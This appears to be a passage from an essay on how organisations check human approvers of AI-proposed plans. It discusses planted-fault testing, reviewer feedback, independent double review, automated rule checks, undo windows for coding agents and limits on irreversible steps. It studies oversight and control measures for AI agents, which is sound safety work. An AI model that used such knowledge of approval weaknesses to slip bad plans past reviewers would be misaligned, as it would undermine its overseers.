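Airports already test screeners with planted faults on a large scale. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes threat image projection, which many countries require. The software inserts the image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training. Airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those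 that had not, but the detailed performance data are secret, so outsiders can't check how well it works.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets in itself improves detection. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T, each followed by feedback, students found a larger share of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, students got better at finding the one the researchers planted but not the other. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes.

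An airline that planted only fuel errors might therefore make its dispatchers better only at finding fuel errors. Planting many kinds of fault would spread the benefit, but each kind would appear less often. The experiments also added targets at a much higher rate than an airline might plant faults. The extra displays in the first experiment raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas one planted fault per hundred plans would raise the share of bad plans from 0.5% to about 1.5%.

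Feedback seems to make people either more or less willing to report problems, depending on when they get it. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because nearly all the messages confirmed that no target was present. Feedback on planted faults alone reminds people that faults exist. An organisation that only wants to measure its approvers should plant faults infrequently, as Evans and colleagues did. If it wants to keep them alert, it should plant faults more often and give feedback immediately, accepting that its figures will then come from approvers who have had regular practice.

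### Alternatives to approving every plan

If planted faults show that an approval step is weak, an organisation can strengthen or replace it in several ways. The expected loss per proposed plan is q × a × C, where q is the share of proposed plans that are bad, a is the share of bad plans that reviewers approve, and C is the average cost of a bad plan, so halving any of the three halves the loss.

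On a random 5% of tasks, a person could plan without seeing the machine's proposal, and someone could then compare the two plans. Out of 10,000 tasks that is 500, or about 167 hours at twenty minutes each, and the sample would contain only two or three bad plans. This catches few bad plans for the time it takes, but it is more useful as a measurement because it shows what people would have done unaided. It also keeps their skills in use and supplies realistic faults for planting. If the comparison turns up no bad plans in 500, the true share is probably below 0.6%.

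If two reviewers each accept 40% of bad plans, their errors are independent, and either can reject a plan, only 16% of bad plans get through. That is 1 in every 1,250 proposed plans. The share of good plans wrongly rejected rises from 10% with one reviewer to 19% with two. But reviewers often make the same errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms missed 45 cancers. The first reader had also missed 32 of them, and in the other 13 cases the second reader dismissed a correct warning from an AI. Skitka's pairs, who shared a screen, did no better than single students. So Article 14's requirement that two people verify a match "separately" matters as much as its requirement that there be two of them. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve cancer detection over having two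 readers, so planting cases isn't a substitute for a good second review.

A program that rejects any route within 20 miles of a severe storm covers only that hazard, but it is as reliable on the ten-thousandth plan as on the first, however rare such routes are. It makes sense to have a program check every rule it can test, and to ask people about what the program can't check, such as whether the passenger still wants to go.

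Some misses are slips by people who have got used to answering quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that letting people easily correct their responses reduced such misses. A coding agent could wait a few seconds before acting on an approval so that the person can take it back, which would barely slow the work. This would help most with routine requests, and much less when someone has misjudged a long plan.

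**Limits on irreversible steps.** Drexler's small steps and fixed budgets reduce C, the average cost of a bad plan, instead of a, the rate at which approvers wrongly accept one. Suppose a bad plan costs $25,000 on average, and an organisation makes nine in ten bad plans reversible for $1,250 each. The average cost falls to $3,625, almost a sevenfold reduction. Cutting wrong acceptances from 40% to 10% reduces the loss only fourfold. Approvers could then concentrate on the few steps that nobody can undo and take longer over each one.

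Somebody still has to recognise which steps are irreversible. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, but a customer's records can't be recalled once they go to the wrong address, even if the step looked like sending an ordinary email. Small steps can also add up to something that no single approval covered. Stopping is not always safe, either. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a procedure that halts a system "in a safe state". An office program can usually do this by waiting, but a flight crew already between two storms needs another route.
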